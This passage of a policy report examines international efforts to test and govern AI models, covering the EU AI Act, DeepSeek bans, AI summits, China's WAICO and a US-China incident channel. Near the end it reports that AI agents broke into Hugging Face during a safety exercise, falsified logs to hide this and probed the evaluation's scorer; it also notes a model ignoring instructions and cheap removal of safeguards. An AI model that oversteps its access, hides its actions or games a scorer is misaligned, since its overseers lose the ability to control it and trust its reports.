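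Foreign testers also cannot make the developer explain its model. Z.ai published no results of its own on GLM-5.2's hacking abilities, safeguards or resistance to hijacking. It disclosed more about GLM-5.3, including scores on two hacking benchmarks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai wrote in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" during later training. A government tester would want to ask when the company noticed, what caused it and whether the next model will go further, but Z.ai does not have to answer.

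The lack of training records matters here too, because Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to.

Test results for the original files may also not apply to altered versions. CAISI did not test versions with the built-in refusals removed, so it treats its results on misuse as a lower bound. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, stripping the safeguards from GLM-5.3 costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

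### What the EU can demand

The EU has more legal authority over Chinese developers than Britain or the United States, because its AI Act covers foreign providers that place a general-purpose model on the EU market. Free distribution can count as placing a model on the market, and a recital lists direct download as one way of doing so. A Chinese company that offers its weights to European businesses is therefore probably covered, while one that serves only Chinese users is not.

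Providers must keep technical documentation, give companies that build on the model information about it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers outside the EU, including Chinese developers, must appoint an authorised representative inside it. The representative, who is subject to European law, keeps the documentation and deals with the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

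Developers of open models are exempt from much of this. If the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model, and the weights and architecture are public, the developer does not have to appoint a representative or prepare the documentation. It must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary. GLM-5.3 has an MIT licence, one of the most permissive licences. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, licences that make large users seek separate permission do not qualify for the exemption, so Chinese developers who adopt the terms described by the House committees could lose it.

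They also lose it if the model poses "systemic risk". The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A common estimate is six operations per active parameter per token (a word or part of one) of training data. By DeepSeek's figures, V3, the model underneath R1, used 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the threshold.

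Training compute is a rough guide to danger. Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and that later training alone more than doubled its scores on benchmarks for exploiting flaws. The Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users, so it could still apply the stricter rules to a dangerous model below the compute threshold.

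The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and request access through an API or to the source code. It can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was $105 million, according to CAISI, so the €15 million limit would apply, and a full fine would be more than a tenth of that revenue. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025, such as R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

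These powers apply only to models on the European market, so the Commission has no general right to test models before release. A developer with no representative, staff or money in the EU may ignore a fine, and an order to withdraw an open model would not remove copies already downloaded.

Providers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Mistral but no Chinese company. It is unclear whether any Chinese company has signed since, or whether the Commission has used its new powers against one. Those powers are less than four months old, and a first case would probably take longer.

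### National bans

Governments acted much faster against DeepSeek's app, mostly under laws on privacy and security. Their measures differ in whom they protect:

| Place | First action | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | January 2025: the privacy regulator barred DeepSeek from processing Italians' data | The public |
| Taiwan | January 2025: the digital ministry told government agencies not to use DeepSeek | Public bodies |
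| Australia | February 2025: the government banned DeepSeek's products from its systems and devices | Federal government staff |
| South Korea | February 2025: the privacy regulator had new downloads of the app suspended | New users among the public |

DeepSeek told the Italian regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. In South Korea, however, it appointed a local representative, changed its privacy policy and had the app back in the stores by the end of April 2025. The Korean case shows that a government can get a Chinese developer to change its conduct when the developer wants access to that country's market. Both regulators were asking about personal data, though, and neither obtained a test of the model's capabilities.

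Bans on government devices, like the one proposed in the China FIREWALL Act, put less pressure on a developer but are a sensible way to protect official secrets. Ownership can also be a concern. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reports that Alibaba's alleged ties to the Chinese state have worried American and European regulators, though Alibaba denies the ties. Politicians in Washington are still arguing about whether to ban Chinese models or only restrict them.

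Banning an app does little to stop people from using model weights they have already downloaded. Rakuten could build on DeepSeek V3 without the app, and criminals can do the same. In late September and early October 2026, hackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee, citing public reports, says the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. South Korea's privacy regulator had dealt with the DeepSeek app more than a year earlier, but its powers over an app could not have prevented the model's use in an attack.

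## 2025 and 2026: summits and UN bodies open to all countries

China signed the final texts of the AI summits in Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026, and it founded an international AI organisation in Shanghai. The UN set up a scientific panel on AI and a forum for all its members. None of these bodies has tested a model or required a developer to submit one.

### Paris, February 2025

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the summit's final statement, according to the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada. China signed, but the United States and Britain refused, as Business Standard (2025) reported.

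The American and British refusal to sign split the group that had backed testing at Bletchley, because the other eight countries in the group and the EU all signed. Kenya signed too, so every member of the Network except the United States and Britain agreed to a text with China. Only months earlier, the American and British institutes had jointly tested unreleased American models.

The American and British governments had different objections. Three weeks into Donald Trump's second term, Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with national security.

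The text supports the British complaint. Its priorities include wider access to AI, less market concentration, jobs and the environment. It commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on safety but only "notes" the voluntary commitments made there. The companies that signed in Seoul had promised to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit, but the statement does not address whether they did. It contains no new request to developers about testing.

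The signatories renewed their commitment to start a UN dialogue and a UN scientific panel on AI. They also looked forward to several events, including China's World AI Conference in July.

### China's own organisation

At that Shanghai conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). An action plan released there, reproduced in Digital Watch's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls AI an "international public good". Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese foreign ministry official, said any willing government could join WAICO, which would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

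A year passed before any other country formally announced that it would join. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). The founders included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but no G7 or EU country (The Business Times, *Waico*). Iran, Vietnam and others signed on 31 July, and by November there were 38 signatories.

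China's legislature was the first to ratify the agreement, on 6 November, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The Russian government's approval took effect on 26 November, the Russian business site Klerk.ru reports. In November, EconoTimes said the organisation was still preparing to become fully operational.

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* summarises the agreement. A Council of members will take decisions and a Secretariat will carry them out. WAICO's first priority is to help members develop their own AI capacity through training, joint research and policy exchanges. It will also match countries that need AI with suppliers, and support the UN's work. The agreement promotes safe AI in general terms, but SESEC's summary contains no duties for developers and no plan to test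 models. Ma's technical guidelines could eventually change that. SESEC asks whether members with little technology of their own would then adopt Chinese standards.

Some Western experts doubt that WAICO will do much. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a July discussion at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Speakers called WAICO more an exercise in "optics" than a source of clear commitments. They also said it had few African participants, which is unfair, since ten of the 29 founders are African. The criticism about optics is harder to answer until the organisation does something. The speakers also suggested that China had so far helped other countries build AI capacity more by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

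### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the next summit in the series that began at Bletchley. It was the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). According to an official release quoted in The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), 88 countries and international organisations endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. A later Indian count was 91. The United States, China, Russia and Britain all endorsed it.

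The New Delhi declaration was the first since Bletchley that both the United States and China backed. China had not joined the Seoul texts, and the United States had not joined the Paris one. They could both accept the New Delhi declaration probably because it committed them to so little. Its principles are voluntary, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, and it stresses respect for national sovereignty. Only one of its seven themes is secure and trusted AI. The others include economic growth, science, skills and wider access to AI resources.

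Developers therefore left New Delhi with no new duty to let anyone test their models. But India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the summit had brought in promises of more than $250 billion in infrastructure investment, according to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration*.

### The UN's scientific panel and the Geneva dialogue

In 2024, UN members agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. The panel has 40 members from all five of the UN's regional groups. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who led the scientific report commissioned at Bletchley, and the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel assesses existing research and does not test models itself.

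The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues, it found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. It also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control agents lagged behind. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel's main worry is that governments need evidence before they act, but clear evidence may come too late. Bengio said science could not currently guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm.

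The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the panel's work. Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments want assessments that take account of politics, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. Keeping to evidence may have made the panel's report easier for both Washington and Beijing to accept, but the report contains no requests or requirements for developers.

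The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. All 193 UN members could attend, and 163 sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. More than 60 ministers came, along with over 1,000 companies, charities, universities and other organisations. The United States sent a White House science adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The EU's representative warned against a race to the bottom.

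The meeting ended with a summary by its two chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. It covers the divide between rich and poor countries, human rights, the protection of children, and the need for more computing power and skills in developing countries. A chairs' summary records the discussion and is not binding, so the Geneva meeting also created no new obligations for developers.

At a separate UN summit on AI in Geneva that week, CAICT, the think tank that announced the Chinese companies' 2024 commitments, launched an initiative inviting organisations worldwide to pool their resources for evaluating models. It is unclear who has accepted.

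The ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis will co-chair the second dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026). Participants in the Brookings discussion pointed out that the General Assembly had so far authorised only this one further session.

### The call from Bridgetown

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

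Guterres went further on testing than the Paris or New Delhi texts. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* reports that under his proposal, independent evaluators would examine advanced models, and countries would report serious incidents across borders. He does not want one set of rules for everyone, but he told the summit that national approaches should be compatible, with comparable assessments and common terms, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

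Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reports that the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said the proposed framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that Washington or Beijing had committed to it. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for it.

Other governments are collecting signatures for stronger controls. A call by Norway and Finland for control of frontier models has the support of 32 states and the European Commission. Seventeen states and ten AI developers have endorsed another call, from a summit hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France. Supporters can join these calls without waiting for the whole UN to agree, but they do not gain access to any model by doing so.

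### Small and open meetings compared

The table compares what the two kinds of meeting had produced by early December 2026. The first column covers the like-minded session at Bletchley, the Network and its members' joint tests.

| | Like-minded meetings and the Network | Paris and New Delhi summits | UN panel and dialogue | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | Ten countries and the EU at Bletchley, ten members in the Network. China in neither | 60 signatories in Paris, without the US and UK. 88 to 91 in New Delhi, with the US, UK and China | Open to all 193 UN members. 163 sent delegations to Geneva | 38 signatories, with China and without any G7 country |
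| Governments of leading developers | US and France | China and France in Paris, the US as well in New Delhi | US, China and France are all UN members | China |
| Company participation | Ten companies backed the Bletchley testing plan, none of them Chinese | Executives attended, but the declarations gave them no testing duties | Companies attended and sent in views | No formal role reported |
| Access to unreleased models | With the developer's consent, mostly for the US and UK | None | None | None |
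| Tests carried out | Three joint exercises, and US-UK tests of several models | None | None | None |
| Survival after changes of government | Continued under new governments in London and Washington, with "safety" dropped from the Network's name | Series continued. The US refused to sign under Trump in 2025 and endorsed the next text in 2026 | One more dialogue authorised. A new secretary-general takes over in January | Too new to judge |

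Open meetings have included more countries, and small ones have clearly done better on access and tests, though it is less clear that their size was the reason. The G7 is also small. At its summit in Évian in June 2026, the leaders had lunch with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral. The leaders adopted nine declarations but, at least in the account by Tanner and colleagues, no plan to test frontier models. The Network produced tests because its members had institutes whose job was to test.

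### The case for small groups

In 2024, Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* argued mainly that a network of testing institutes could keep up with AI better than a body modelled on the UN's climate panel. AI changes much faster than the climate, so such a body might always be late, while a network that meets often could revise its methods as models improve. The record supports this. The Network launched a year after Bletchley with its first joint test already done, while the UN took almost two years to get from the Global Digital Compact to a two-day meeting.

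The more common argument is about trust. Liz Truss wrote, when she opposed China's invitation to Bletchley, that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit. On the related matter of sensitive information, participants in the Brookings discussion suggested separating what developers publish from what they show only to official institutions and evaluators.

Fear of leaks is a strong reason to limit who tests unreleased models, but a weak reason to limit who joins most of the Network's work. The first two exercises used downloadable models, so Chinese testers could have joined them without learning any American secrets. The pre-release tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 did require a lot of trust, but they involved only two governments. Fear of leaks therefore justifies a very small group better than it justifies a network of ten that leaves out China.

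The Brookings article also expressed hope that a small group would grow into something wider. It described China's role as one of the critical issues to settle before the Paris summit, and suggested that Beijing may have approved Zhipu's signature in Seoul as a "trial balloon", to see what would happen if leading Chinese companies signed such promises. But the Network had ten members when it launched in 2024 and still had ten in 2026, while WAICO gained nine signatories in its first four months.

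Britain may try again through the G20, which includes both the United States and China. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's G20 presidency to build a "coalition of the willing" on AI regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). He plans to outline his ideas at a G20 meeting in Florida in December. It is unclear whether he wants China in the coalition.

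### The case for open forums

Soon after Bletchley, Connor Horsfall wrote in *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat* that the world could not solve a problem of this kind without China's support. Horsfall conceded that Truss might well be right about China's promises but thought Britain should still try to build agreement. Gill argues for broader coverage in an interview with Goldberg, in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*. He says ordinary systems can also harm people wherever someone deploys them without safeguards or knowledge of local conditions, so the danger is not limited to frontier models built in a few American and Chinese laboratories.

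Open forums have covered more countries, but their texts require very little. China could sign in Paris and New Delhi without changing how it supervises any developer, and so could the United States in New Delhi. Horsfall's argument still holds in one respect. If China eventually accepts a duty to test its developers' models, it will have to do so in a forum it has joined.

Guterres has argued for including all countries on grounds of legitimacy. At the conference where China launched WAICO, he said AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) describes the dialogue as a rare opportunity while other ways for countries to cooperate are shrinking. Guterres said that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never before taken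 part in a discussion on AI. Their inclusion matters because governments are more likely to accept rules that they helped to write, though few such rules exist so far. Some participants in the Brookings discussion found the Geneva debate abstract and doubted that the UN would achieve much unless Washington and Beijing first cooperated on specific matters, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models.

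Open forums might also give excluded countries less reason to set up rival bodies. SESEC describes WAICO as the result of years of Chinese effort to shape an alternative system of governance rather than accept the existing one. Several participants in the Brookings discussion worried that WAICO and Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on chips and other AI supplies, would together split the debate into two camps.

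The timing gives this argument only limited support. China proposed WAICO eight months after its exclusion from the Network, which could suggest a response. But China had signed the Paris statement five months before the proposal, and the UN was about to create a dialogue with a seat for China. The United States also had a seat in that dialogue when it launched Pax Silica in December 2025. Both governments were apparently willing to form their own groups even when an open forum was available, so admitting China to the Network might not have prevented WAICO.

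The record also does not show that China's presence prevents shared tests, because no open forum seems to have tried one. UN members could choose a model with public weights, agree on questions in their own languages and compare the answers, much as the Network did under Singapore's leadership. The obstacles would be a lack of money, computers and staff, and most governments' other priorities. A test of an unreleased model would be much harder to arrange, but the Network has no right to conduct one either.

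### Countries with no frontier developer

Most governments have no frontier developer to supervise. Their banks, hospitals and ministries use American models, Chinese models or both, and these governments have little reason to choose a side. Kenya helped the Network test AI agents, signed the Paris statement and then became a founding member of WAICO. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and WAICO three weeks later.

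Continued access to AI models is a large part of what these governments want. After Washington held back Anthropic's Fable 5, many Pax Silica members sought reassurance that they could keep using American frontier models, according to Tanner and colleagues. Participants also said several companies were turning to Chinese models, or mixing them with American ones, where the American products were too expensive or hard to get. A safety agreement that cut off access to either country's models would be unpopular in these countries, even if it made the models safer.

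Before the Geneva dialogue, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress in its statement to the dialogue. Capacity-building also serves safety, because a country can't respond to an attack without trained people. Gill cites World Bank figures that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer incidents, while low-income countries have six.

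Testing abroad only partly meets the needs of governments with no testers of their own. Barbados can use CAISI's reports on Chinese models and UK AISI's results on hacking. But Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, a member of the UN panel, said in Bridgetown that models perform much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to Berliner Zeitung. American and Chinese testers have little reason to check whether a chatbot gives safe medical advice in Bajan, the creole of Barbados. Participants in Bridgetown proposed regional pools of AI chips, which would let countries run and test open-weight models themselves. Guterres also wants a fund for building AI capacity, with about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the summit's declaration names no donors.

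Mottley wants to use Barbados's position as a customer. She said that if an AI company's agent hacks a bank in Barbados, the company should pay, and that the right to switch a system off should be a condition of buying it. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a large developer could refuse and lose little business. The Caribbean countries together, or the African Union, would be harder to ignore if they set the same conditions and also asked for test results. But they could bargain only with developers that sell to them, and a right to switch a system off would not cover a copy that a hacker had downloaded.

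## 2026: direct talks between the United States and China

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and to set up an incident channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi met three times between May and November. American officials have also described understandings on testing and on military decisions, but the two governments do not appear to have put either in writing. Neither government has offered the other access to an unreleased model.

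### Geneva and the nuclear statement, 2024

The two governments first held talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Biden and Xi called for a meeting of experts. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), they compared their approaches to AI safety and risk management. *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports that the Americans also raised the misuse of AI "by China and others", while the Chinese protested against American "restrictions and pressure".

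The delegations had different purposes. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation, and the agencies that usually negotiate on technical AI matters only supported it. Beijing seemed to want the talks mainly to steady relations with Washington. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, which treated AI as a matter of national security and technology governance.

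That November, Xi and Biden agreed that humans must remain in control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Each president could make this promise without learning anything about the other country's AI models, because the promise concerned only his own armed forces. There was little further cooperation for the next year and a half.

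### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. A few days later, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that he and Xi had agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. This could end a two-year freeze on direct engagement, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China* (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*).

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the dialogue's purpose to CNBC, saying the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to TAG24. The Chinese spokesman, Guo Jiakun, spoke more generally of AI serving "the progress of human civilization". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found a similar difference in the two governments' accounts of the whole summit, with Washington advertising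 deals and Beijing a doctrine. She thought the resulting ambiguity suited both.

Bessent's goal is hard to achieve while developers publish their models' weights. Since late August, criminals have been able to download GLM-5.3, which CAISI judges to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking. To keep the next such model from criminals, Beijing would have to stop Chinese developers from publishing its weights, and Washington would have to do the same with American developers. Neither government has publicly promised to do this.

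### Washington, September 2026

The two sides prepared for the September summit partly through their trade negotiators. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report in China Daily, confirmed that the teams had discussed AI during consultations on economic issues. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent used these meetings to work on the incident channel. His prominence is a little awkward for cooperation on testing, because the government's AI testing body, CAISI, belongs to the Commerce Department rather than his own. Commerce also writes the chip controls that Beijing wants lifted.

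After the summit of 23 to 25 September, each government published its own summary. The American fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", also on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "in November 2026". In both texts, the governments agree to establish a channel for incidents, which the Americans call SI incidents and the Chinese call AI incidents.

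The substance is the same in both passages, so the dialogue and the channel are the best-established results of the year's diplomacy. They are also very general, and in these passages the governments did not define an incident, say who would answer a call, or give developers any tasks.

The two governments also had a minor dispute over what to call the technology. Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use his term, and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like it, but the Chinese text kept "AI" throughout. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". American accounts of what Xi has agreed to may therefore go further than Beijing would, which matters for some of Bessent's later claims.

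The leaders also described the dialogue's limits differently. Xi told Trump that the two countries could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump told reporters after the summit that America was leading by at least a year and would not be "putting on brakes". "I'm not looking to open it up," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He presumably meant American technology in general, but an unreleased model with its safeguards off would be an obvious example.

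On 28 September Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone, while repeating that Beijing wants the UN to have the central role in governing AI (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). Bessent suggested that future talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors.

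### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November, a week before travelling to China, Bessent told an audience in New York that the two sides "expect to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

This is the closest either government has come to including pre-deployment testing in the bilateral talks. But best practices are methods, and American testers could explain them to Chinese testers without sharing a model or any test results. The Network has already published much of this advice, so Beijing would gain most from asking the people who apply it what has gone wrong. Bessent was also describing an expectation, and no known Chinese statement matches it.

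Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called for more coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump said they both saw safety measures as positive, at least on a minimal basis. When a journalist asked what that meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech outlet iDNES.cz (*Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*). The next day he said they had agreed to create some joint safety mechanisms (TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*).

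Bessent then told CNBC that the presidents had reached an understanding on AI in warfare. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". These rules differ, because a drone that picked its own target in a small skirmish would break the first but arguably not the second.

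VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the understanding was not in any written statement released after the talks. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone clearly defines which decisions humans must make. An officer who approves every strike the software proposes, after a few seconds on each, has little control over the decisions. The 2024 nuclear statement is narrower, but much clearer about which decision it covers.

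The evidence for the various agreements therefore differs in strength:

| Subject | American source | Chinese source |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | White House fact sheet, September | Official list of outcomes, September |
| Incident channel | White House fact sheet, September | Official list of outcomes, September |
| Exchange of practices for testing before release | Bessent's speech, 10 November | No matching statement known |
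| Humans in military decisions | Bessent's interview, 20 November | Xi's general call for human control of AI |
| Joint safety mechanisms | Trump's press conference, 20 November | A general pledge of more cooperation on AI |

It is unclear whether the November session of the dialogue took place. Experts who spoke to VOA expected it during or around the APEC summit. The Korea Times suggested that the September text might refer only to the presidents' own meeting. If so, the exchange happened on 19 November, but an hour's conversation on trade, Taiwan and AI would have left little time to compare testing methods.

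The new Board of Trade met by video on 13 November, and its agriculture group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). Neither government appears to have announced a comparable meeting on AI. Officials may have met without announcing it, since security talks often get less publicity than talks on farm exports. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, shortly before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

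Expectations for the dialogue were low. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends frequent contact between technical experts in the main agencies, and warns against treating the exchange as a negotiation over trading concessions. That seems sensible for testing methods, which each side can share without losing much, but less suitable for access to models, which neither government is likely to grant without getting something in return.

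### How the incident channel might work

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful test of the channel, although both the attacker and the victim were American. According to VOA, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the platform during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible, according to its technical report of August 2026.

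If the agents had instead broken into a similar platform in Shanghai, with the same timing, the Chinese company would probably have noticed first and told the Chinese authorities. The authorities would have known about the attack but not who was behind it. If they had traced it to American servers, they might have suspected American intelligence. Tsinghua CISS, the Beijing security research centre, warns that governments could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. OpenAI had the best evidence that American intelligence was not involved, but did not understand it until a week after the attack ended.

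The most useful call during that week would have been a question from Beijing to Washington. Bessent has instead described a channel for each side to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A government can't send such a warning until it knows that one of its developers is responsible. The channel would therefore work better if the victim's government could also use it to ask about an incident, and if the other government had to question its developers and reply within a set time.

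Once OpenAI knew, it would have had to tell the US government. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both countries first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such a requirement, the channel works only if companies are willing to tell their government about embarrassing failures, even though it may pass the news to a rival.

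Neither country seems fully prepared for this. Laws in some American states provide for incident reports, but these may not reach the federal officials who would call Beijing. China's 2025 guidelines on AI security incidents leave out frontier risks, so a Chinese developer whose agent had escaped its controls might not know whether, or how quickly, it had to report the escape.

The two governments would also need a threshold for reporting incidents, and experts interviewed by VOA suggested different ones. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that badly hurt people or the economy, such as a hospital having to close because an AI system accidentally attacked its computers. Washington would have to report the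 break-in in Shanghai under Triolo's threshold as soon as OpenAI had identified its agents, but it might never have to under Chan's, because an attack on a model-sharing platform can probably happen without hurting anyone or causing large financial losses.

Triolo's threshold gives earlier warning but could produce many calls if agents often enter systems they should not. Chan's would keep the line free for emergencies, but the first call might come after the damage. As a compromise, technical staff could exchange routine notices under the lower threshold and involve senior officials only under the higher one. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that news should quickly reach both leaders if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

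After a warning, Chinese officials could block the agents' addresses, cancel stolen passwords and check whether the agents had entered other Chinese systems. They could also choose not to retaliate. They couldn't switch off the agents, which ran under OpenAI's control, so they would have to ask the US government to make sure OpenAI did so. The US government's order to Anthropic in June suggests that American officials could act within hours.

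Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe Washington, since a government caught spying could falsely blame a runaway agent. The falsified logs would make an innocent explanation harder to prove. An independent investigation could help. METR examined the July attack and reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. But the report came six weeks after the attack, and in a crisis the two governments would need an answer much sooner.

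The warning could also be sensitive, because if American officials explained exactly how the agents got in, they would give a rival a working method of attack. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well the two sides protect such information. He suggests that technical staff in existing safety institutions or new regulatory bodies could run the channel, though public statements still do not identify who will.

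The channel would work much less well for open-weight models. If a hacker attacks an American bank with a downloaded DeepSeek model, DeepSeek can't see the attack, so even a strict reporting duty in China would produce no warning. American investigators might identify the model afterwards and ask Beijing for help, but the attacker could be in any country. Bessent has publicly complained about "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, but the channel is better suited to incidents like the one OpenAI caused in July.

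### Chip controls and Beijing's replies

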